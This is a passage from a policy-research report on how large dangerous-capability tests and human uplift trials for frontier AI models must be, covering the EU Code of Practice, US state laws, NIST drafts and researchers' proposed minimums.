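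The Code also doesn't specify what the sample should be large enough for. Forty questions may be enough for a 50 percent threshold but are far too few for a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

A strict official could rely on the definition instead of the examples. If a developer had the resources for 400 questions but wrote only 40, its result is hardly as accurate as scientifically possible. But no test would meet that standard if it were taken literally, because one more question always adds a little accuracy. The definition is therefore grounds for objecting to a very small test, but it doesn't set a sample size that a developer could plan for in advance.

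The requirement can also become stricter or looser with circumstances. Signatories must usually use state-of-the-art methods, which the Code defines as going beyond current best practice. If researchers settle on better ways to plan test sizes, developers may therefore have to adopt them without any amendment to the Code. But one recital allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. That seems sensible for a weak model, which may fail a short, easy test so badly that a long, difficult one would add nothing. The quick automated checks that developers run during a model's development are exempt from the rigour standard.

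### The numbers the Code does contain

The Code does give numbers for other matters. Evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results, and the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The suggested qualifications for an evaluation team include three years of work in a relevant field, as an alternative to a PhD or to having designed a recognised test. One example of a reasonable search for outside evaluators is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

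These figures say little about how much evidence a test produces. A well-qualified team could spend all 20 days on a single task.

The developer must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples help show what a test looks like, but they are a weak check for faults. If a software error spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would have only a 41 percent chance of including an affected run. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. It can ask for more, and the developer must then provide a "sufficiently large number", with no figure specified.

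The report must also describe how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores, where a comparison exists. The required contents do not explicitly include a confidence interval or a power calculation.

### A margin for uncertainty

The Code's requirement for a safety margin comes closer to addressing small samples. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for the limitations and uncertainties of their assessment. The Code's examples include weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and abilities that improve after the test. The examples don't include chance error, but it is plainly an uncertainty of the assessment.

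For the 40-question laboratory test, a developer could account for chance error by comparing the upper confidence bound, instead of the raw score, with the tier. A score of 16 out of 40 would then be too uncertain to place the model below a 50 percent tier. With the same 40 percent score on 400 independent questions, the upper bound would be about 44 percent, and the model would be placed below the tier. This would give developers a reason to run longer tests even without a fixed minimum number of questions.

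The Code does not require this method, however. The developer chooses the margin, and must justify it and describe it in the report to the AI Office. A developer could pick five percentage points without any calculation, and it would be up to the AI Office to object. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the public receives at most a summary of the report.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

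If a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, the Code exempts the developer from bringing in independent evaluators, updating its report every six months and publishing a summary.

To qualify, the developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed the full assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model's scores on "light-weight" benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

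The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" can be read in two ways. A developer might take it to mean that any difference too small to be statistically significant can be ignored. A short test would then make the exemption easier to get. Under the assumptions of Miller's worked example, a 40-question test with one attempt at each question would miss a 15-point improvement about 70 percent of the time. On the other reading, the margin of error itself has to be negligible, which could require a test as long as the 969 questions in Miller's example. A benchmark of that length is hard to call light-weight if experts have to write the questions.

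Some tolerance is unavoidable, because almost no model would qualify without it. Suppose the developer runs ten independent benchmarks and the new model is exactly as capable as the reference model. The new model has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark by luck, so the chance that it scores higher on none of them is about 1 in 1,000.

The Code also lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk, but it requires them to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This favours the stricter reading, because it makes imprecision count against the developer. The Code does not specify how wide the margin should be.

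A series of small increases could still go undetected. The reference model must have completed a full assessment, but the exemption's conditions don't prevent a model that skipped outside evaluation from becoming the next model's reference. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This rule helps if someone discovers a problem with the reference model, but not if each comparison was too imprecise to show an increase.

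### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can run its own tests. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how its staff interpret "large enough".

The experts who chaired the drafting worried about whether the AI Office would have the staff to do this. In their statement on the Code's publication, they supported increasing the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and pointed to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as a better model for recruiting technical specialists. They also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. That guidance would be the quickest way to explain what an adequate sample is, since it would not require revising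 the Code.

### State and federal measures in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not set a minimum number of test items, trials or participants.

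The law does make a company's own promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore be penalised for using 40 test items if its framework promised 300, whereas using 40 would not breach a framework that specified no number. This gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of their policies.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes an approach similar to California's after amendments. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat their tests, but it would still have let developers decide how large those tests should be.

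The White House announced on August 3, 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a date for companies to start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). If the framework sets a minimum number of tasks, outsiders cannot check whether that number is adequate.

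### Official guidance on test size

Voluntary guidance covers statistics in more detail than these laws do. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft of the guide NIST AI 800-2, and NIST accepted comments until the end of March. The draft is for technical staff who test language models and agents, and it covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. It still appeared to be the latest version in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cited it in its own best-practice document.

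The International Network's advice covers cost as well as statistical power. Drawing on the NIST draft, it includes cost control among its principles of test design, along with comparability between models and relevance to real use. It recommends that evaluators try a small run first to avoid wasting money. It leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice.

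Balancing statistical power against a budget is not enough for a rule-out claim, because the sample an evaluator can afford may be too small to give a result precise enough to support the claim. That approach is reasonable for someone comparing chatbots for a business.

The Network's advice on dividing up the items can also greatly increase the number a test needs. If only 20 to 30 percent are kept for the final result, an evaluator who needs 153 independent items for the laboratory test would have to start with 510 to 765. Starting with only 40 questions would leave 8 to 12, and a model that failed all 12 could still have a true success rate as high as 22 percent.

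A footnote in the Network's document describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute number of items used for tuning is usually what matters. An evaluator with a large collection can therefore use a smaller share of it for tuning. An evaluator with a small collection has no easy solution, because using the same questions for tuning and for the final score would probably make the score misleading.

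Other parts of the document would also help a reader judge a safety claim. The Network tells evaluators to report uncertainty, prefers varied test items to ones with shared quirks, and describes preregistration as best practice. It also mentions worst-case statistics as suitable for risk assessment, since an average can hide a rare but dangerous success.

However, the document is about existing automated tests. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, expert assessments or human uplift studies. Agent tasks are also formally out of scope, although the Network notes that many of the same practices apply to them. Its advice to use a power analysis "where possible" therefore does not cover several methods developers rely on for their most serious judgements.

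Official guidance on human studies is at an earlier stage. On November 24, 2026, NIST asked for comments by February 22 on a first draft about measuring uplift (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). ("SI" presumably stands for super intelligence, which NIST now lists among its topics.) NIST does not yet have a final guide for researchers planning a human uplift trial.

### What developers should disclose

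If nobody fixes the size of a test, readers at least need to know what it was. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for question sets and other benchmarks that measure chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria. A report on a model earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the stricter version. These are the criteria most relevant to sample size:

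| Subject | Minimum disclosure | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Number of unique items used | If the developer used only part of a test, the size of the whole and how it chose the part |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, standard error or similar measure | Number of runs behind the result |
| Rule-out scores | Whether a score could be strong evidence that a capability is present or absent | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
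| Overall conclusion | Evidence that could have changed it | Whether the developer preregistered its interpretation |
| Human comparison | Number of people, their qualifications and their results | How the developer recruited them, and the uncertainty in their results |

The standard is voluntary and covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a very poor one. McCaslin and colleagues limited it to reporting because they wanted a standard that companies could meet without much more work than a rigorous test already involves. A minimum sample size would have required some companies to write new tests.

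STREAM's requirement to report the number of unique items prevents one of the easiest ways to exaggerate a test's size. One of its example answers describes a test of 48 questions with an average of six laboratory steps each. Reporting only the 288 graded steps would make the test look six times as large. But the criterion does not require developers to disclose how many questions share a scenario, so readers still could not work out the effective sample size.

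The uncertainty criterion has a similar gap. In another of the model answers, a fictional AI model averages 47.3 percent over ten complete runs, with a 95 percent interval of 42.1 to 52.5 percent. The width of that interval matches the variation between the ten runs, which had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so it doesn't show how the model would do on new questions.

If a model solved the same 23 of 48 questions in every run, an interval of this kind would have zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from about 34 to 62 percent. McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators choose the measure, so a developer could report either interval and meet the criterion.

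Readers also need to know the number of runs to interpret a maximum score. The maximum tends to rise with more runs because the model has more chances to do unusually well, so the best of ten runs is not comparable with the best of two. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum score to be the most informative results in most cases, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

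The criterion on rule-out scores is probably the most useful for a regulator, because it requires the developer to explain what a result means. In the model answer, the developer preregisters that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60 percent or more would be weak evidence for that ability and would lead to further testing. The threshold is 60 percent because novices with an undergraduate science degree got that score on the same multiple-choice test.

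If a developer applied that rule to a test of 48 independent questions, a model with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would score below the cutoff about 46 percent of the time by luck. To reduce this to 5 percent, the developer would have to lower the cutoff to 22 correct answers, or about 46 percent. This may not matter in the fictional case, because the developer argues that the test is much easier than giving real laboratory help, which leaves some margin for error. But the developer would need to show that the margin is large enough, and the criterion does not require a calculation.

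For full credit on the overall conclusion, a report must also state whether the developer preregistered its interpretation. Read literally, the standard does not require preregistration, since a developer can meet this requirement by honestly answering "no". That answer would still be useful, because readers could then treat the conclusion with more caution.

In McCaslin and colleagues' example answer, the developer shares its decision rule with the British and American government institutes before testing. The rule moves the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold, such as a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points or scores above the expert average on two or more benchmarks. A rule like this makes it harder to explain away a bad result later, but its reliability depends on the sample behind each condition. If a trial is too small to measure a 30-point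 uplift, it could miss a real one by chance, and the developer could leave the model in the lower tier while following its own rule correctly.

STREAM allows a developer to withhold sensitive details from the public if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. A developer could usually publish the number of items and the width of an interval even when the questions must remain secret, because those figures would rarely help an attacker.

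### Company policies and practice

Companies mostly define their capability thresholds in words. As McCaslin and colleagues note, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the ability to help a malicious novice with biological or chemical weapons as one form of high risk. OpenAI's policy also includes a promise to describe the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, and Anthropic's includes a promise to release key information about its evaluations. Neither promise includes a requirement for how precise a result must be.

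Some companies set scores in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses "indicative thresholds", test scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses "alert thresholds" as an early warning. Fixing a score in advance limits a developer's freedom to reinterpret the result, but these policies don't set a minimum number of test items.

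xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually definite number. It set a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 on restricted queries. This measures whether the model's safeguards make it refuse, and a model could pass while having the dangerous knowledge. Even so, it shows why a numerical threshold needs a sample size. If a model refused all of 20 queries, its true answer rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Excluding a rate of 5 percent takes 59 refusals in a row, or 93 queries if the model answers one of them.

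Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gave the number of attempts at the RNA design task, but outside reviewers were left unsure how many experts took part in the expert review. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to name a score for CB-2, and STREAM would require that score for full credit on rule-out scores.

For a model that outscores human experts in virology, Anthropic no longer relies on ruling out the lower threshold, CB-1, and applies the safeguards anyway. A minimum sample size would make little difference there, because a more precise score would not change the safeguards. It would matter for the higher threshold, CB-2, which Anthropic still concludes the model does not reach. The evidence for that conclusion includes long design tasks and the opinions of a few specialists, which are much harder to add than multiple-choice questions.

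## What minimums have researchers proposed?

No published proposal appears to set a single minimum number of items for all dangerous-capability tests. Researchers who go beyond asking for a "large enough" sample mostly propose ways to calculate a minimum from other quantities, such as the smallest effect that would matter or the harm from missing a dangerous model. Someone has to choose those quantities, and different choices can change the minimum from demanding to trivial.

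### Human trials that could detect a fivefold gain

Vaccaro and colleagues make the most specific proposal for human uplift trials. They measure uplift as the performance of people who have the model divided by the performance of people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. They propose that each trial have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest ratio that would raise a safety concern, for example five, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

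Raising a trial's power from the usual 80 percent to 95 percent cuts the chance of missing a real fivefold gain from one in five to one in twenty, but takes about two thirds more participants. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most existing trials are too small. Two of the Anthropic trials they reviewed had only 8 and 10 people per group.

They also recommend lenient corrections when a trial measures many outcomes, because a strict correction can hide a real risk. In an ordinary uplift trial, researchers start by assuming that the model makes no difference, so a strict correction makes a real difference harder to detect. This advice is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's stricter approach, because they start by assuming that the model is dangerous, and a strict correction then makes it harder to clear the model.

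Vaccaro and colleagues want missed dangers to count for more than false alarms, but their 95 percent power and 5 percent significance level allow a 5 percent chance of each error. A researcher who considered false alarms less serious could accept a 20 percent chance of one, keep the chance of a miss at 5 percent, and recruit about a third fewer people.

The choice of five is harder to defend than the choice of 95 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues offer it only as an illustration and leave regulators to set the thresholds, such as a ratio above which a model must be reviewed. The largest of the nine measured ratios in their survey of public studies is 2.5, so a regulator who adopted five would treat all of those gains as too small to matter.

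The effect of a limit set as a ratio also depends on how many people can do the task unaided. If 30 percent can, even a model that made everyone succeed would stay under a fivefold limit. If one person in 10,000 can, a fivefold gain raises the success rate to only one in 2,000. A regulator would probably also need to limit the absolute success rate.

When nobody in the unaided group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, which deserves the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio could easily be due to luck. If ten unaided people each have a 10 percent chance of success, all ten will fail about 35 percent of the time, and a single success in the aided group would then trigger the warning.

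The proposal comes from a position paper and is not binding. Vaccaro and colleagues urge funders to make preregistration a condition of their grants, which could give the proposal some force.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed at a laboratory planning task without a model, and 6 of another 30 succeed with the model's help. The uplift ratio is 2. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly 30 percent of the time, so researchers using an ordinary significance test would report no significant difference.

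But the same data are compatible with a very large effect. By a standard approximation, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.9. The trial is too small to tell whether the model is slightly unhelpful or makes people nearly six times as likely to succeed.

Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore require an equivalence test before anyone claims that a model is safe. It starts from the opposite assumption:

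1. Before the trial, the researchers fix the limits within which an effect would be too small to matter. Here they might choose a ratio of five as the upper limit and one fifth as the lower.
2. After the trial, they assume that the true ratio is five and calculate how often a trial would give a ratio of 2 or less.
3. They do the same at the other end, assuming a true ratio of one fifth and calculating how often a trial would give 2 or more.
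4. If both probabilities are below 5 percent, they conclude that the true ratio lies within the limits. The method's name, two one-sided tests, comes from these two calculations.

In the example, the probability in step 2 is about 8 percent, so the researchers cannot rule out a fivefold gain. Checking whether the whole 90 percent interval lies between the limits gives the same answer more quickly. Here the interval's upper end is 5.9, which is above the limit of 5. Only the upper limit matters for a safety decision, because a model that makes attackers less effective does not add to the danger.

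If the trial had 60 people in each group and the same success rates, 10 and 20 percent, the interval would shrink to about 0.9 to 4.3. The researchers could then rule out a fivefold gain, even though the difference between the groups would still not be statistically significant. With a limit of three, the model would not pass. With 600 people in each group, the doubling would be highly significant, but the model would still pass with a limit of five. An equivalence test can therefore clear a model that measurably helps attackers, as long as the help falls short of the limit.

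### Registering the plan in secret

A developer that saw an interval ending at 5.9 might be tempted to set the limit at six and claim to have chosen it beforehand. Preregistration prevents this, but a public plan for a biological weapons study could reveal dangerous methods. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes, such as those in the United States and the United Kingdom, keep these plans in repositories with restricted access. Independent reviewers would check the methods before data collection began.

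The early review may be more useful than the registration, because a reviewer who notices that a trial could detect only a tenfold or larger gain can ask for more participants while there is still time to recruit them. However, Vaccaro and colleagues do not propose giving the institutes power to stop an undersized trial or to prevent a developer from citing one. That power would have to come from a regulator that refused to accept unregistered results.

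The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines preregistration strictly for automated tests. Evaluators should review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model being tested. Writing that draft would make it hard to put off deciding what an unclear result will mean.

### A stricter standard for false alarms

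*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also gives advice on sample size, but to guard against false positives rather than missed effects. Its 33 guidelines cover trials of AI's effects on people in general, including benign uses such as office work. For new claims about such effects, it recommends a significance level of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, on the grounds that early false positives would set bad precedents for a young field.

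Researchers should plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people) when earlier studies give no better guide. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent power takes roughly 170 to 300 people in each group. Testing whether the effect differs between subgroups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many.

Using the 0.5 percent significance level could make a dangerous-capability test more likely to miss a real effect. If a developer planned a trial with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level and then applied the 0.5 percent level without recruiting more people, the trial's power would fall to about 50 percent, so it would miss a real effect of the planned size about half the time.

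In an equivalence test, though, the strict 0.5 percent level would protect the public, because a false positive is a mistaken claim that the model is safe. The guidelines suggest considering equivalence tests where researchers expect little or no effect. A regulator that adopted the 0.5 percent level would have to specify that it applies to claims of safety and not to the detection of uplift.

The target of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations is a cautious planning assumption for researchers who don't know what effect to expect, and isn't based on how dangerous an effect would be. A smaller effect could still be alarming if it moved a few capable people past the last obstacle to a weapon. Under the guidelines, researchers should separately define a practically important effect before the analysis, but the guidelines don't specify who should define it for weapons. They are intended as a starting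 point for standards, parts of which could become mandatory later.

Some researchers doubt that power calculations suit every human study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that descriptive studies have no objectively optimal size, though larger ones are more likely to capture important interactions between people and the model. In these studies, staff learn where the model helps by watching participants attempt a laboratory protocol. The argument seems right for studies meant to discover how uplift happens, but it would not justify using a small one to claim that uplift is absent.

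### A floor based on the cost of a mistake

Kaur derives a minimum for tests of the model itself from L, the harm of releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm of delaying a safe one. If an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful, L is 100, and release is worthwhile only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 in 100 or lower.

The evidence required depends on the odds before the test, O₀. If those odds are even, the result must be 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. Kaur uses the inverse of this ratio, τ = 1/(L × O₀), which is 0.01 here.

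Next comes the number of trials. Call the worrying rate of harmful responses p₁ and the acceptable rate p₀, which Kaur sets at half the worrying rate. If every trial comes back clean, the minimum number is

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

If the worrying rate is 1 percent, each clean trial lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by about half a percent, so it takes 915 clean trials to lower the odds a hundredfold. If the rate is 0.1 percent, it takes 9,204.

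The cost ratio has little effect on the minimum. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the minimum from 915 to only 1,372. The odds before the test matter far more, as this table for L = 100 shows. Kaur's figures are in the second row, and the same formula gives the others.

| Belief before the test that the model is acceptable | Clean trials needed, worrying rate 1% | Clean trials needed, worrying rate 0.1% |
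|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,351 | 13,595 |
| 50% | 915 | 9,204 |
| 90% | 478 | 4,813 |
| 99% | 2 | 21 |

A developer that was 99 percent confident in its model could meet the minimum with two clean trials. Kaur would require evaluators to state their prior odds, so others could criticize such an assumption, but developers could still make it. A regulator using the formula would have to set the prior odds itself, perhaps at even odds for every new model. Otherwise, the most confident developers would face the lowest minimum.

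Kaur acknowledges that few estimates of the harm rate have been published for advanced models. The worrying harm rate could be set as a policy limit, the highest rate that officials would tolerate, rather than as an estimate of how the model behaves. Nobody would then need to measure it before the test, but officials would have to defend the number, just as they would have to defend a fivefold limit on human uplift.

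The 915 trials must also produce no harmful responses, and a model with a harmful-response rate of exactly 0.5 percent, which Kaur calls acceptable, would achieve this only about 1 percent of the time. The evaluator could continue testing after a harmful response, but each one adds about 138 trials to the number needed. A model at the 0.5 percent rate would need roughly 3,000 trials on average to bring the odds down to 1 in 100. The figure of 915 is therefore realistic only for models with much lower rates.

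### Fitting the claim to the test

Kaur's other proposal limits what a developer may conclude from a test of any size. After 520 clean trials, a developer can always state that the harm rate is probably below 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. If the worrying rate is 1 percent, it can also claim that the result has shifted the odds at least tenfold towards safety. If the worrying rate is 0.01 percent, it should make only the first claim.

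Kaur offers a template with 22 fields to make safety claims checkable. The developer would complete it for each type of harm before using a clean result to argue that a model is safe. One field is the minimum detectable effect, which the developer must set before the test. Others cover the test's power to detect that effect, what counts as a trial, how similar the items are, the cost ratio and the prior odds.

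Kaur's template lets the developer choose the size of the detectable effect, so a test that could detect only a huge change would satisfy it as long as the developer had stated that limit in advance. The template would still be a considerable improvement on current reports. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful responses and trials.

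The last field is for harms so rare that no practical number of clean trials would provide much evidence of safety. There the developer would state that clean results cannot establish safety and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur does allow that a developer could make a rare harm testable by changing what the test counts. A grader that also flags borderline responses will record more events, and a test can measure common events with fewer trials. The developer would then need some reason to think that borderline responses are evidence about catastrophic ones.

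Other reporting proposals also require evaluators to explain their sample size but don't set a minimum. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators how they chose the number of items, the number of runs and the minimum detectable effect for the decision at hand, and whether they justified their significance level. A developer could answer that it used all the questions it could afford, which would help a regulator decide how much weight to give the result.

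*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), written for researchers who compare language-processing systems, recommended choosing the length of new tests based on the size of the effect they should be able to detect. It also recommended expanding or retiring any test that had become too short to detect typical improvements. A similar rule for dangerous-capability tests would stop developers from relying on a question set that could no longer distinguish a new model from its predecessor, however well it had worked in earlier years.

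### A European body to write the specifications

Paskov and colleagues propose that a standing taskforce of experts set the numbers, and suggest no figures of their own for sample size or statistical power. The taskforce would sit within the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts or the Advisory Forum, both established by the EU's AI Act. It would publish standards for evaluating general-purpose models and update them regularly, for example every twelve months.

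The taskforce would also describe which experimental results would demonstrate that a risk is present. That comes close to setting the smallest effect of concern, so the taskforce's membership would matter a great deal. The Scientific Panel's members must be independent of the AI industry, while the Advisory Forum could include industry experts. The Panel seems better suited to this task because companies have an obvious interest in a high threshold, though the Panel could still take technical advice from developers.

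Paskov and colleagues wanted the standards to guide tests run by developers and by the AI Office, and wanted the taskforce to audit the methods. They also warned against overly rigid standards, because extra procedures could discourage new evaluators from entering a field short of talent, and meeting a standard could create a false sense of security. They therefore wanted the taskforce to identify tests for which a standard would not improve safety.

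Paskov also led the work on RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which draws on fields such as psychology, economics and biology. It covers question sets and human uplift studies for general-purpose AI (GPAI), from design to documentation. Its intended readers include developers that the AI Act requires to test their models. The International Network refers evaluators to it for advice on designing human studies. RAND presents its advice as preliminary suggestions, so developers are not required to follow it.

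### What commenters asked NIST for

Of the responses to NIST's draft guide to automated testing, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) came closest to asking for a fixed minimum. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models and found that an agent given the same task under the same conditions often succeeds on one run and fails on the next. The comment asks NIST to treat repeated runs of each task as a "fundamental protocol requirement" instead of an optional setting. The researchers run each task five times themselves, but they did not ask NIST to require a specific number.

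The proposed minimum of five runs is mainly meant to show whether businesses can rely on an agent, and five runs will often reveal one that behaves erratically. Five runs are less reassuring when testing for dangerous capabilities, because an agent that can complete a particular attack one time in ten would fail all five 59 percent of the time.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) did not mention sample size. The alliance and 17 other civil society groups asked for tests of discrimination in areas such as housing and lending. The alliance had tried the draft guidance on models that recommend homes to buyers and concluded that the most important decisions concern what to measure. The groups also called for tougher testing standards in high-stakes fields, an approach that could include larger minimum samples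 for more dangerous capabilities.

NIST seems to be moving away from uniform tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that a further NIST draft, published in August, gives organisations a four-stage method for building evaluations around their own objectives, as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Setting a single number of test items for every developer would fit poorly with that approach, but developers could still be required to justify the number they choose.

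A regulator that wanted to impose a minimum would also have to show that the burden was reasonable. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) says that regulators have no established method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate to the risk, and that without one their rules may protect too little or cost too much. Kaur's formula compares the harm from an unsafe release with the harm from a needless delay, but it leaves out the cost of the trials. It gives the same minimum of 915 trials whether each one is an automated prompt that costs a few cents or a task that takes a specialist a week to write.

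## What size of effect could human uplift trials detect?

Each extra data point in a human uplift trial is usually another person, whom researchers may have to pay for days or weeks of work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that trials have a 95 percent chance of detecting a fivefold gain. The number of people a trial must recruit to meet that target depends heavily on how many people can do the task without the model.

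### From an effect to a head count

Suppose each participant either completes the task or fails. For two equal groups, a two-sided 5 percent significance level and 95 percent power, the standard formula for the number of people per group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who succeed without the model, p₂ is the share who succeed with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. Replacing 1.645 with 0.842 gives the number for 80 percent power.

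| Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | People per group, 95% power | People per group, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% (fivefold) | 80 | 49 |
| 5% | 10% (double) | 720 | 435 |
| 1% | 5% (fivefold) | 470 | 285 |
| 1% | 2% (double) | 3,840 | 2,320 |

The formula gives figures that are slightly too low when few people succeed. An exact test, which suits small counts better, raises the first three figures for 95 percent power by roughly 5 to 12 percent.

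With power that high, a result of no significant difference is fair evidence against a fivefold gain, provided the researchers guessed the unaided success rate correctly. If only 1 percent of people succeed unaided, instead of the expected 5 percent, a trial with 80 people per group would detect a fivefold gain only about 30 percent of the time.

An equivalence test is safer because it uses the success rates that the trial observed, but it needs more participants. If 5 percent of participants succeed with or without the model, the trial needs roughly 100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a fivefold gain, and roughly 500 per group to rule out a doubling.

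### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, the largest of its kind at the time. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters (77 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

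The researchers planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to succeed. Detecting that difference with a one-sided test and 90 percent power required about 75 people per group. In fact, 5 of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and 4 of the 77 in the model group (5.2 percent) succeeded. With a baseline that low, detecting the same 2.1-fold gain would have required about 275 people per group. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) also overestimated the success rates, expecting 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the model group.

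The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. For these people, tasks and models, the trial therefore excludes a threefold gain but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12 percent of the model group succeeding. A regulator could accept this trial as support for a rule-out claim if its limit were a fivefold gain, but not if its limit were a doubling.

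Active Site registered the trial before it began, and registered a detailed analysis plan before the analysts learned who had used the models. The researchers still had to switch to an exact test because so few people had finished, and to lower the pass mark for one task because the materials they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. Both changes seem reasonable, and the analysts were still blinded at the time. A rule requiring preregistration would need to allow such amendments.

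Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, which gave them more information from the same 153 people. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and 69 percent of that group completed the cell culture task, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is the same as the main result's by coincidence.

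Counting the steps each participant completes increases statistical power, but researchers must then decide how much each step matters. A novice who completes most of a procedure has produced nothing, but might have succeeded with another month.

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Detecting that gain from a baseline of 6.6 percent with 95 percent power takes about 137 people per group, nearly twice as many as Active Site had.

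In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain. This is only opinion, but it suggests that a limit of five may be too lenient, because a model just under that limit could nearly double the risk.

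### Novices at a keyboard

Trials on a computer can collect many more answers from each person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found a clear effect with only 57 novices. Ten of them, from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, worked through 206 questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each typically attempted one long programming or design task, either with or without models.

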